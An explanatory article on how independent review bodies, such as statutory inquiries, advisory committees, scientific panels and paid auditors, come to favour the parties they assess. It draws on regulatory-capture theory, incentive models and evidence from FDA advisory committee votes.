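# Capture of independent commissions and review bodies by the interests they assess

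## What is an independent review body, and what counts as its capture?

A review body is a commission, inquiry, advisory panel or outside auditor that assesses a matter and reports on it. Governments appoint review bodies after disasters and before difficult decisions, companies hire them to check accounts and products, and international organisations convene them to judge scientific evidence. The sponsor is whoever sets up the body and pays for it. The assessed party is the company, industry, profession or part of government whose conduct or product is under review, and it has a stake in the result. A review body is independent to the extent that it can reach and publish conclusions the assessed party dislikes without that party being able to stop or punish it.

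A review body is captured when the influence of the party it assesses has lastingly tilted its work towards that party and away from its public purpose. The term "capture" comes from the study of regulators, the agencies that write and enforce rules for an industry. Review bodies mostly report and recommend, so the idea needs some adjustment to fit them.

### Kinds of review body

Four kinds cover most cases. The details vary between countries, and the first row follows British law.

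| Kind | Who appoints | Who pays | Powers | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory inquiry | A government minister | The minister's department | Can compel witnesses and documents; cannot rule on liability | The minister, then Parliament and the public |
| Government advisory committee | The department or agency that wants advice | The same department or agency | Advice only | The department or agency |
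| Scientific panel | An academy, agency or international body | The appointing body; members often serve unpaid | Weighs existing evidence; usually cannot compel any | The appointing body, usually with publication |
| Paid outside auditor | The company under audit, through its board or shareholders | The company under audit | Access to records by law or by contract; can refuse a clean opinion | The board and shareholders, or whoever the contract names |

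The statutory inquiry has the strongest powers in the table, but its sponsor still keeps much of the control. Under the United Kingdom's *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister may set up an inquiry when events have caused, or could cause, public concern. The minister appoints the chair and every other panel member, and writes the terms of reference, which set out what the inquiry may examine and must answer. The chair then runs the proceedings and can order people to testify or hand over documents. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence, for which the original Act allowed up to 51 weeks in prison in England and Wales.

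Chairs rarely need to go that far. Panels usually ask informally first, and the official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* record that in past inquiries the vast majority of people complied. The power matters when somebody refuses, as Johnny Mercer, a former veterans minister, repeatedly did when an inquiry into the conduct of British forces in Afghanistan asked for the names of his sources. The law firm Kingsley Napley pointed out that he could face jail. Many inquiries have no such power, and Fieldfisher's *A practical guide to commissioning and conducting investigations and inquiries* advises sponsors that most depend on cooperation.

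Even after the hearings begin, the minister can use the Act to amend the terms of reference, restrict public access to hearings and documents, suspend the inquiry while other investigations or trials run, or close it before it has reported. The minister must consult the chair before changing the terms, suspending the inquiry or closing it, but does not need the chair's consent. The minister must also give Parliament the reasons for a suspension or an early end. The publisher must release the final report in full, except for material that the law or the public interest requires it to withhold. The public interest here includes protecting commercially sensitive information. The Act does not prevent a minister from sponsoring an inquiry into the minister's own department. These powers caused significant concern before the Act came into force, according to the trade publication Local Government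 Lawyer.

The minister must not appoint anyone to the panel who has a "direct interest" in the matter or a "close association" with an interested party, unless the tie could not reasonably be seen as affecting the panel's impartiality. The official notes, under the heading *Constitution of Inquiry* (2005), define a direct interest as a particularly strong concern with the events, and a close association as personal or professional links, for instance with a witness. Expertise in the subject does not disqualify a person. The law reform charity JUSTICE found few criteria for choosing a chair beyond impartiality, and its *When Things Go Wrong* calls the result a "tap on the shoulder" system. One chair recalled being told in an evening phone call that the Secretary of State was delighted the chair had agreed to serve, which left "little room to negotiate".

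An appointment process can look bad, and lose an inquiry the trust of the people it most needs to reach, without producing a biased report. People affected by the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, told JUSTICE that they had less confidence in the inquiry from the start because its chair was widely seen as a political pawn. The inquiry's final report, in 2024, still blamed decades of failure by central government and dishonesty by manufacturers of building materials.

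The other kinds depend on their sponsors in different ways. An advisory committee typically sees what the department chooses to show it, and the department can ignore its advice. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a fair balance of viewpoints among the members and, with exceptions, open meetings. Scientific panels work mainly from studies that others have designed and paid for. A company's outside auditor has the closest tie, because the company it assesses is also its sponsor.

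### Why sponsors appoint them

The most obvious reason to rely on an independent review body is expertise. Few ministers can judge a vaccine trial or the fire resistance of cladding, and few shareholders can inspect a company's books.

Credibility is at least as important. In February 2025 the British government described public inquiries as "widely considered to be an independent, legitimate and trusted method" of investigation (UK Parliament, *Publication of the Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries*, 2025). A minister's assurance that the department behaved well would persuade hardly anyone, and a company's assurance about its own accounts is worth little to a lender. An outsider's assurance is valuable because people believe the outsider could have reached the opposite conclusion. A party with something to hide therefore gains most from a reviewer who only appears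 independent.

A review body also spreads responsibility. A minister who closes a hospital on a panel's advice can point to the panel if the decision goes badly. Reviews also take time, and the sponsor can decline to comment or act until the report arrives. The Bloody Sunday Inquiry, into the shooting of civilians by British soldiers in Londonderry in 1972, took 12 years and cost £192 million, according to Local Government Lawyer. Length alone is poor evidence that anybody wanted delay, though. The inquiry's cost and duration helped persuade the government to pass the 2005 Act, partly to keep later inquiries shorter.

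A sponsor can take credit for commissioning an inquiry and then ignore its findings with little consequence. A House of Lords committee complained in 2024 that government has no obligation to act on an inquiry's recommendations or to give reasons for rejecting them. Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries* notes that an inquiry cannot follow up with the government either, because it ceases to exist once it reports.

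### A test for capture

The most useful definition of capture comes from *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), which applies the word when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interests, and that the industry sought the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

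Each of these needs some adapting for a body that writes reports. Carpenter and Moss ask for a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning an account definite enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong. For a review body, the public concern that led to the review is a safer basis for this account than the terms of reference, because the sponsor wrote those, and a sponsor with something to hide may have left out the awkward question.

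The shift is harder to see in a commission than in a regulator, because a regulator makes hundreds of decisions over decades, while a commission may report once and dissolve. For a commission, "repeatedly" has to refer to the many choices within a single review (which witnesses to call, which documents to pursue, how to word a finding) or to successive panels on the same subject.

Intent is the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test to meet. It is not enough that an industry benefited from a decision or had a motive to influence it. The intent must be the outside interest's, so the reviewers themselves may be sincere. James Kwak, a contributor to their book, describes cultural capture, which is influence through shared outlook, status and social ties, without payment or threat. Carpenter and Moss accept that this happens and hold it to the same standard. If a panel of retired officers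 goes easy on the army because its members see the world as the army does, they would call it capture only if the army worked to bring it about, for example by pressing for those members to be appointed. Otherwise the panel is still biased and serves the public just as badly, but the remedy is different.

Carpenter and Moss concede that such a strict standard will miss some real cases. They accept this because they think false diagnoses are currently much more common. Other writers use far broader definitions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whose definition covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention. That definition is convenient for an economist modelling influence in general, but it is too broad for accusing a particular panel of capture, because it would include a hearing at which a company's engineers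 corrected a mistake in the panel's arithmetic.

### Legitimate influence, bribery, incompetence and co-optation

The engineers in that example exercised legitimate influence. Assessed parties usually know more about their own products and conduct than anyone else, so a panel that refused to hear them would do its job worse. The panel should change its view when their evidence is sound. Influence becomes a problem when the panel changes its view for some other reason, such as dependence on the party's goodwill, or when the party supplies only the evidence that suits it.

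Bribery, a payment or favour in exchange for a decision, is narrower than capture. It can be a means of capture, but a single bribe may buy only one finding and leave the rest of a body's work intact, and much of what people call capture involves no bribe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about regulators, whose capture "need not be a corrupt one".

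Incompetent reviewers can also clear a party that deserved blame. They lacked time or skill, or they misread a document. The result may look just like a captured report, and Carpenter and Moss list mistakes and coincidence among the innocent explanations for a decision that benefits an industry. What separates the cases is the party's part in the error. A company that floods an auditor with paper so that a bad contract goes unnoticed has done something that mere bad luck has not. (Standards of proof are a subject in their own right.)

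Co-optation is initiated by the organisation rather than by outside interests, but it can still end in capture. The sociologist Philip Selznick developed the idea in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor region of the South. He defined co-optation as an organisation absorbing outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability or existence. Formal co-optation gives the outsiders seats and titles but little power, while informal co-optation gives them real influence, often without public acknowledgement. The Authority brought in the region's established farming interests to secure local support, and those interests then steered its agricultural programme towards better-off farmers.

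In capture, an outside interest sways the body, whereas in co-optation the body or its sponsor gives the outsider a place on it. A government that gives its fiercest critic one seat on a panel of twelve may be co-opting the critic. The consultants John Kotter and Leonard Schlesinger, writing for managers in 1979, said that those who co-opt someone in this way want the person's endorsement, not their advice.

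Selznick's own case shows how the one can turn into the other. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* analysed five years of performance data from 500 public organisations and found support for the claim that outside partners can bias an organisation's work towards its more advantaged clients. These were not review bodies, and such a bias does not by itself establish intent, so the finding only makes the mechanism plausible. In a talk fifty years after his book, Selznick was still warning against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's goals (presented in Hirsch, Baol and Lancaster, 2015, *On Sustaining Research Agendas*).

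### Strong and weak capture

Capture comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be with none. They call it strong when the damage is so great that the public would be better off with no regulation, or if the policy and agency were completely replaced. They suspect that some weak capture exists nearly everywhere, and they object to the habit of treating any sign of it as a reason for abolition.

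Capture of a review body is strong if it leaves people worse off than they would be with no review, and weak if they are still better off. A report that merely says too little can hardly be worse than no report, so strong capture usually requires false reassurance. Suppose a product has ten dangerous faults, all of which an honest auditor would find. With no auditor, buyers would run their own checks and find four. If a captured auditor reports six, and buyers rely on the audit and stop checking, they still learn of two more faults than they would have found themselves, so the capture is weak. If the auditor reports only two, they are worse off than with no audit, and the capture is strong. The same auditor could be harmless in a market where buyers kept checking for themselves. The harm a captured review body does therefore depends on how much less other people check because it exists.

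The reviewers' loyalties alone therefore do not determine how strongly a body is captured. Carpenter and Moss note that regulation devoted wholly to an industry's interests could still count as weakly captured if what the industry wants happens to serve the public tolerably well.

They also describe corrosive capture, in which firms weaken rules or enforcement, whereas the older worry was that firms obtain rules to keep competitors out. Corrosive capture fits review bodies better, because the usual complaint is that they are too lenient, either softening a finding or making a recommendation that nobody has to follow.

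### Who captures, and by what routes

Much of the literature assumes that the captor is an industry. Carpenter and Moss use "regulated industry" as shorthand, but say that labour unions or activists could fill the same role. A government department, an army or a profession can have just as much at stake in a review, in reputation and careers if not in profit. The British police did after the Hillsborough disaster of 1989, a crush at a football ground in Sheffield that killed 97 Liverpool supporters. In 2012 an independent inquiry found that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed unruly fans (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The case shows how far a public body may go to control the official account, though it is not an example of capture, because the inquiry exposed the cover-up. When government reviews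 government, the department under review may also be choosing the chair, which few companies can do.

There are four main ways to influence a review body. Whoever appoints the members can pick people likely to agree with them. Reviewers who hope for another contract have a reason to please the client who pays them. Whoever sets the terms of reference and chooses the evidence can settle much of the answer before deliberation begins. Finally, a sponsor may delay adverse findings, publish only part of them or ignore them, and may decline to reappoint the people who wrote them, which the next panel will notice.

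## Why would a body built to be independent come to favour those it assesses?

Political scientists and economists have proposed answers since the early 1950s. Most of them studied American regulatory agencies, which last for decades and depend on a legislature for money and powers, so parts of their theories apply poorly to a commission that dissolves after a year.

### Commissions that age into dependence

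The classic case is the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railroads. Farmers and commercial shippers had pushed for it because the railroads charged them excessive and discriminatory rates. By the middle of the twentieth century the ICC had become the railroads' ally. In *The Marasmus of the ICC*, Huntington (1952) attributed the change to the commission's need for political support. A permanent agency needs more supporters than opponents to keep its budget and powers, and to survive.

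Until the First World War, farmers and shippers supported the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Shippers lost interest once it had ended the worst abuses, farmers lost political weight as the country urbanised, and the presidents of the 1920s had little wish to restrain business. The railroads had meanwhile decided to accept regulation, and the ICC came to rely on them because it needed their cooperation to run its expanding programmes.

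The railroads proved useful allies to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). In 1950 the president proposed nearly identical reorganisations of the ICC and five other commissions. Railroad witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate blocked the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13 but allowed four of the other five.

Some of Huntington's evidence that the ICC favoured the railroads in return is weak, because it comes from their competitors, the truckers, who complained that the ICC treated the public interest and the railroad interest as synonymous. Huntington also cites at length the railroads' praise for the ICC, but a fair regulator might earn such praise too. The ICC's own words are stronger evidence. In 1932 it acknowledged that the demand for regulating truck charges came chiefly from the railroads, who wanted minimum charges to stop truckers from undercutting them, but it still endorsed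 the regulation of trucking. Huntington concluded that the ICC had lost its claim to independence and should come under the Department of Commerce. A critic attacked that remedy but, as Huntington pointed out in *The ICC Re-Examined*, did not defend the ICC itself.

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein generalised this kind of history into a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. He described a young commission as crusading but inexperienced, facing an industry with better lawyers. As public attention fades, the commission settles into routine and avoids conflict, and in old age it mainly protects the industry's existing position.

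Bernstein drew the life cycle from a handful of agencies and gave no measure to tell a mature commission from an old one. A few years later, in *The Regulatory Process*, he complained of a "conspicuous shortage of empirical studies" of how regulators operate. Age may also be the wrong explanation for a commission's decline. In Huntington's account, the ICC switched supporters successfully after the First World War, but declined because it failed to switch again when trucks and aircraft began to overtake the railroads.

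This mechanism cannot operate within a single inquiry, because a temporary commission does not last long enough to age and has no budget to defend the following year. It can affect standing advisory committees, and also audit firms, which survive only as long as someone keeps hiring them.

### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler dropped the idea that regulators start well and decay. He held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs primarily for its benefit from the start. His reasoning owes much to Mancur Olson's work on collective action. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from it the conclusion that a small group of producers will organise more successfully than a large number of consumers.

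Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which he estimated cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 for each of some 200 million people. Hardly anyone will study oil policy to save $25, but a refiner with millions at stake will hire lobbyists and support helpful candidates. Elections do not correct this, because people vote rarely and on many issues at once. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries will face determined opposition from all ten and win few votes for it, because most voters won't notice.

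His evidence was thin, as he admitted. He showed that in the early 1930s American states tended to allow heavier trucks where trucks were less of a threat to railroads, which fits the theory. He also tried to predict when states began licensing eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, using the size of each occupation and its concentration in cities. Of the 22 estimated effects, nine were statistically significant. All nine were in the direction he expected, but he called the results "not robust".

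In the 1970s and early 1980s, the United States scrapped much of the regulation of trucking, airlines and telecommunications that had supposedly served the established firms, according to a fifty-year assessment in ProMarket. The theory also does not obviously explain this deregulation, or the wave of consumer and environmental law in the same period.

Stigler's mechanism affects commissions mainly through the sponsor. The minister who picks a retired judge to chair an inquiry, and who writes its terms of reference, cares far more about votes and campaign money than the judge does. The imbalance of effort applies more directly, since a company under review will send lawyers and experts to every hearing, while most of a million customers who each lost a small sum will stay at home. The prediction is weaker where the victims are few and their losses enormous, as after a fatal fire, because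 bereaved families have strong reasons to organise.

Stigler thought criticising the ICC for favouring railroads was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that anyone who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". He did not work out what that reward should be.

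### Collusion over hidden evidence

Laffont and Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published in a journal in 1991), model how a reviewer can come to favour the party it assesses. Their model has a firm, an agency and Congress, which correspond to the assessed party, the reviewer and the sponsor. The firm's costs are either low or high, and at first only the firm knows which. Congress pays the firm and relies on the agency to investigate, so that it doesn't overpay a low-cost firm that pretends to have high costs. The agency sometimes finds proof of the true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and report that it found none.

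If the agency's proof shows that the firm's costs are high, the firm has no reason to suppress it. If it shows that costs are low, disclosure eliminates the firm's extra profit, S, so the firm will pay for silence. The payment may be a bribe, but a job after the official leaves the agency is more common. Giving the agency a benefit worth $1 costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ is the extra cost that arises because bribes are illegal and favours are an inefficient way to transfer value. The firm can therefore offer a benefit worth at most S/(1 + λ), and Congress must pay the agency at least that much more for proof than for an empty report. If S is $10 million and each dollar of benefit costs the firm two dollars, the reward for disclosure has to be at least $5 million.

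That is expensive, so Congress also has a reason to shrink the stake. It can offer the firm contracts that leave a low-cost firm less extra profit to protect. These contracts also weaken the firm's incentive to cut costs, so the threat of collusion does damage even if nobody pays a bribe.

In the model, a group gains power over the agency when it benefits from the sponsor's ignorance, because the agency can offer to withhold what it knows. Two opposed groups can both be in this position. In one version, a polluting firm wants its low costs hidden to protect its profit, and local residents want high costs hidden because an uninformed Congress orders less output, which reduces pollution. The two pressures add up instead of cancelling. This result depends on Congress being unable to shut the firm down, but it suggests that hearing from both sides does not necessarily make a panel neutral.

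Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress itself is benevolent, which they call "clearly an oversimplification". They also assume that the firm and the agency can make a secret deal and trust each other to keep it, although no court would enforce it. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, suggest how such trust might arise. When a firm regularly hires former regulators, everyone can see that it rewards lenient ones, so it does not have to promise anything.

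This theory applies to temporary bodies as well as permanent ones, since a reviewer needs only one chance to bury a document. Taken literally, it implies that commissions are alarmingly easy to capture. Members usually receive the same fee whatever they find, or no fee at all, so they gain nothing by disclosing and any stake is enough to tempt them. Laffont and Tirole count a reviewer's dislike of doing favours as part of λ, which makes silence more expensive to buy but not impossible. In practice, several panel members and a secretariat may have read the same document, and buying all of them is harder than buying one agency.

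### The arithmetic of a paid reviewer

An outside auditor has a simpler problem. Suppose that the auditor has found something bad, and that the next engagement with the same client is worth V. The client renews with probability p0 after a favourable report and p1 after an adverse one. A false favourable report comes to light with probability q, and exposure then costs the auditor L in fines, lawsuits and lost clients. Honesty brings an expected p1V, and a false report brings p0V − qL. Honesty pays only if

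qL ≥ (p0 − p1)V.

Suppose an auditor's future business with a client is worth 1 million, and the auditor has a 90% chance of keeping it after a false favourable report but only a 30% chance after an honest unfavourable one. The false report then gains the auditor 0.6 million in expected future business. If exposure would lose the auditor 2 million, lying is profitable on average when fewer than three in ten false reports are exposed.

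If renewal does not depend on the finding, p0 equals p1, the right-hand side is zero and the auditor loses nothing by being honest. This is Stigler's advice about commissioners, expressed as algebra. Better detection and heavier penalties also help, but they have limits. With the same L and renewal probabilities, lying is profitable on any engagement worth more than about 3.3 million, even if exposure is certain. The largest clients are therefore the hardest to audit honestly, unless L grows with them.

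The client need not threaten anyone. The gap between p0 and p1 depends on what the auditor believes, and a few stories about colleagues who lost contracts may be enough to create it. The auditor can also soften the report instead of lying outright, for example by mentioning the fault on page 80 in mild language. Suppose this raises the chance of renewal from 0.3 to 0.7. Because each statement in the report is defensible, the probability of exposure is only 0.05, and exposure would cost only 0.5 million. The expected gain is 400,000 and the expected penalty 25,000. On these invented but not outlandish numbers, softening nets 375,000, which is more than the flat lie nets whenever q is above about 0.11.

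The formula leaves out conscience. If a false report would trouble the auditor as much as losing 200,000, the required q in the original example falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The formula also assumes that the assessor can expect another engagement. V may be close to zero for a judge at the end of a career, but an academic who hopes to sit on future panels has something to lose even when the current one is unpaid.

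Permanent regulators can face the same incentive. *Protecting the Public Interest* (Bagley, 2010) describes two American bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Office of Thrift Supervision, that were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised. Those institutions could switch regulators by changing their legal charter, so a strict agency could lose income. The Office of Thrift Supervision even allowed one lender, IndyMac, to backdate a capital injection so that it looked sounder than it was.

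Fees cannot fully explain lax supervision before the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve, which earns most of its income from securities it owns, also relaxed capital requirements and declined to examine many mortgage lenders.

### Shared outlook and status

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) attributes some of regulators' favour towards those they assess to cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily believe people they see as members of their own group, people whose status they respect, and people they know socially.

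The support for this comes mostly from laboratory experiments in psychology and economics. People sorted into arbitrary groups give more money to fellow members and trust them more. In one study, researchers named some participants "stars", supposedly for their answers to a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random. The stars then received better offers from others in a bargaining game. Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random.

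Financial regulation offered many opportunities for such effects. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials were often lobbied by people much like themselves at a different stage of their careers. Kwak describes a bank executive who met a visiting team from the new consumer protection agency in 2010 and introduced himself to a man he took for one of its members. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the bank's regular regulator.

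An experiment with strangers and small sums cannot show how much a shared background influences an official who has months to read the evidence. Kwak concedes that usually nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because a person's belief always has several possible explanations. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, which announced the work, Kwak (2013) wrote that the hard part had been telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". Many regulators in the 1990s sincerely thought that lightly regulated markets would make credit cheaper, and some would have thought so even if they had never met a banker.

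Of these theories, cultural capture may fit temporary commissions best. A permanent agency can train its staff and build their loyalty to it over the years, but a commission's members arrive with their professional identities and friendships already formed, and they are often chosen for their standing in the field under review.

### Too much information, or too little

Interested parties can also influence an honest reviewer through the information they supply. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls one form of this "information capture". American agencies must consider every submission on a proposed rule, and, as Kwak summarises her argument, interest groups exploit this duty by inundating officials with complex material.

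An independent body comes to favour those it assesses because its staff are short of time. Suppose a panel's staff can read 40,000 pages before the deadline and a company submits 200,000. The staff will read a fifth of the material, and will probably rely on the company's own summary to choose which fifth. Small organisations that might have challenged the material have even less time, so they drop out sooner.

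Submissions overload a reviewer when they contain technical material that takes expertise to rebut. A large volume of comments is not enough by itself to sway a decision. When the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed in 2003 to free national banks from many state laws, it received more than 2,700 letters. The vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the idea, but the Office kept the core of its proposal. Volume is also poor evidence that a company meant to overwhelm the reviewer, since a complicated product requires a lot of documentation even when its maker is being helpful. Wagner's theory fits rule-making agencies most closely, because they have a legal duty to consider everything. A commission can usually refuse to read an annex, but it has a deadline and a small staff, and may not know which annex matters.

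A reviewer who depends on a biased informant can also learn too little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, is the founding paper on this problem, which economists study as cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot check. Suppose a product's true safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. The panel wants to publish a rating equal to the true number, while the company wants one that is 0.1 higher. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the gap between the published rating and the one it wants.

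Exact, honest reporting cannot last here. If the panel believed whatever number it heard, a company at 0.5 would claim 0.6. If the panel learned to subtract 0.1, the company would claim 0.7. But vague messages can be credible, because the company must then choose between ratings that are far apart. Suppose the company can report only "low" or "high", and the panel responds with the middle of the range it infers. If the cut is at 0.3, the panel rates "low" products at 0.15 and "high" ones at 0.65. A company exactly at the cut wants a rating of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Companies below the cut prefer "low" and those above it prefer "high", so both messages are believable.

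With a bias of b, N different messages can be credible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. For b = 0.1, this expression equals 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so at most two can be credible. A bias of 0.01 would allow up to seven. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the panel learns nothing.

At a bias of 0.1, the panel still benefits from listening, which cuts its average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031. But it learns little more than whether a product is "low" or "high", and it cannot tell which products above 0.3 are barely acceptable and which are excellent.

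The panel in this model knows the bias and allows for it, so its findings are less precise but do not systematically favour the company. The lost precision does favour the company if the panel underestimates the bias, or if it has to clear the company whenever it cannot prove a specific fault. The model also stops applying once the panel can check what it is told, and a temporary body that can compel documents may be better placed to do this than a permanent regulator that cannot.

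Shutting companies out would make things worse. Tai points out in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that firms pay to produce new information partly because they hope to change the result, so a regulator they cannot influence will learn less. He would rather start from a position unfavourable to the industry and let firms use evidence to argue for a better one. A 1984 American law on hazardous waste did something similar by setting default rules that took effect if the regulator missed its deadline.

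### Is capture inevitable?

The record does not show capture to be as general as Bernstein and Stigler suggest. Bernstein describes all commissions as declining with age, and Stigler says regulation serves industry "as a rule". If they were right, building an independent review body would be a waste of effort. Bagley told a Senate subcommittee that some agencies succumb to industry pressure but most "resist it admirably", and that capture does not always last where it does occur. He also warned that claims of capture are hard to falsify, because people who believe an agency is captured can read almost any accommodation of industry as confirmation.

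Later theorists kept the mechanisms of capture but did not treat it as inevitable. In Weingast's (1978) model, producers dominate an agency when the wider public stops voting on its subject, and the agency recovers when the public starts again. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman still thinks Stigler's insight matters but reads it less absolutely. Rules that require proof that a drug is safe and effective, for example, may benefit patients and also favour large companies, which can bear the cost more easily than small ones.

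On this view, the strength of capture depends on design choices, such as whether an assessor's renewal depends on the finding, how often anyone checks reports, and what penalty an assessor faces for a false one. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat changed several of these at once. De Chiara and Schwarz find that letting regulators take industry jobs only after certain kinds of report usually works better than banning such jobs altogether.

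The reply is convincing, but only if the designer wants the truth, which Laffont and Tirole explicitly assumed. Tai accepts that an industry able to influence regulators may also influence the people who design the regulator, but answers that elected leaders can sometimes resist pressure that officials cannot. That is less reassuring when the sponsor is itself under review. A company that hires its own auditor sets the renewal probabilities, and it has little reason to make them equal unless its lenders, its customers or the law require it.

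## Does who sits on a panel change what it finds?

Anyone who can choose a panel's members may never need to pressure them. The best evidence on how much membership matters comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine and often asks committees of outside experts for advice first. The experts vote in public and declare at least some of their financial ties, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without ties.

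### The shared pool

The people best qualified to judge a product have often worked for the company that makes it, or for a rival. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas, Tuite and Sherman, 2005) calls this the "shared pool" dilemma. A company that wants advice on a heart drug looks for leading cardiologists, and so does the FDA. Some experts are kept off committees because of their trade, such as owners of blood banks, who know a great deal about blood products but generally do not sit on the committee that reviews them.

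The dilemma assumes that experts are scarce and that a tie to industry makes a member biased. McComas and colleagues consider both assumptions debatable. They compare a conflict of interest to an inherited gene that makes a disease more likely without guaranteeing it. On scarcity, they note that universities train new scientists every year, but that most people become recognised experts only after a long career, which can include consulting.

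Experts without industry ties seem to be scarcer in some fields than in others. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 16 FDA drug committees and counted each appearance by a member or voting consultant at a meeting. The share of appearances with a declared conflict ranged from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee. On seven of the 16 committees, the share was 20% or less, which the researchers took as a sign that the FDA could find experts without ties if it tried. The lower shares may also reflect lower industry spending on consultants in those fields.

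McComas and colleagues surveyed members at 11 FDA committee meetings in 2003, and 92 of 139 replied. Many seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts. They had some reason for concern, since no cardiologist took part when a committee considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Respondents also rated the impartiality of the process at 6.1 on average on a seven-point scale, but this is weak evidence of impartiality because they had all passed the FDA's screening and were partly rating themselves.

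### How few members it takes

A small bloc can have a large effect on a close vote. Suppose an 11-member panel needs six votes to recommend approval, and each member independently has a 50% chance of voting yes. The chance of a majority for approval is then 0.5. Now replace three of the members with people who are certain to vote yes. Approval needs only three more votes from the other eight, and the chance of getting them is

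1 − (1 + 8 + 28)/256 = 219/256 ≈ 0.86.

A single certain supporter raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.62, and two raise it to 0.75. Three members out of 11 is plausible, since that is 27% of the panel and Lurie and colleagues found a declared conflict in 28% of appearances.

The bloc matters less when the evidence points clearly one way. If each of the other members has an 80% chance of voting yes, approval is almost certain with or without the three bloc members. If each has only a 20% chance, the bloc raises the probability of approval from about 1% to 20%, but the panel still usually votes no.

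The calculation probably exaggerates the effect on real panels. Few members are certain to vote yes whatever the evidence. If a tie raised a member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60%, three such members would bring the chance of approval to only about 0.57. Real members also read the same documents and listen to one another, so they agree more often than independent voters would, and fewer votes are close. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that a respected member with a tie will persuade several colleagues who have none.

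### What the votes of drug panels show

Lurie and colleagues read the transcripts of all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict. Members stood aside because of a conflict only 22 times.

Of the 221 meetings, 76 included a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would not have changed the result of any of those votes. The study came from the consumer group Public Citizen, which had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure of members' interests, so a different result would have suited its campaign better.

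Removing the conflicted members would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four. Much of this pattern may result from counting fewer votes rather than from bias. Up to half of these votes were unanimously in favour, and removing any three people from a panel that voted 10 to 0 reduces the margin by three.

A better test compares members with and without conflicts at the same meeting, since they were judging the same drug. Members with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members with none. This figure describes how individuals voted, so the researchers were wrong to describe it as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug. For members tied to a competitor of the drug's maker, the ratio was 1.20. These members cast 36 favourable votes, compared with about 29.5 in a simulation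 in which they voted like their colleagues without ties at the same meetings.

This is odd, because someone with a stake in a rival company should, if anything, want the drug to fail. One explanation the researchers offered is that any tie to the industry may reflect a generally favourable attitude towards it. That would fit Kwak's account of cultural capture better than simple self-interest would. For ties to the drug's own maker (the "sponsor"), only 11 meetings were usable, and the estimate was too imprecise to be informative.

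Conflicted members can decide a result, as they did at a 2005 meeting held just after the study period. A committee was considering the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. This is a single meeting that became famous because of these votes, so it cannot show how often conflicted members decide a result.

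Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 voting members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the maker of the drug under review had odds of voting in the maker's favor that were 1.49 times those of members with no ties. (The odds of a yes vote are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no.) For members with interests in both the maker and its competitors, the ratio was 1.16, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

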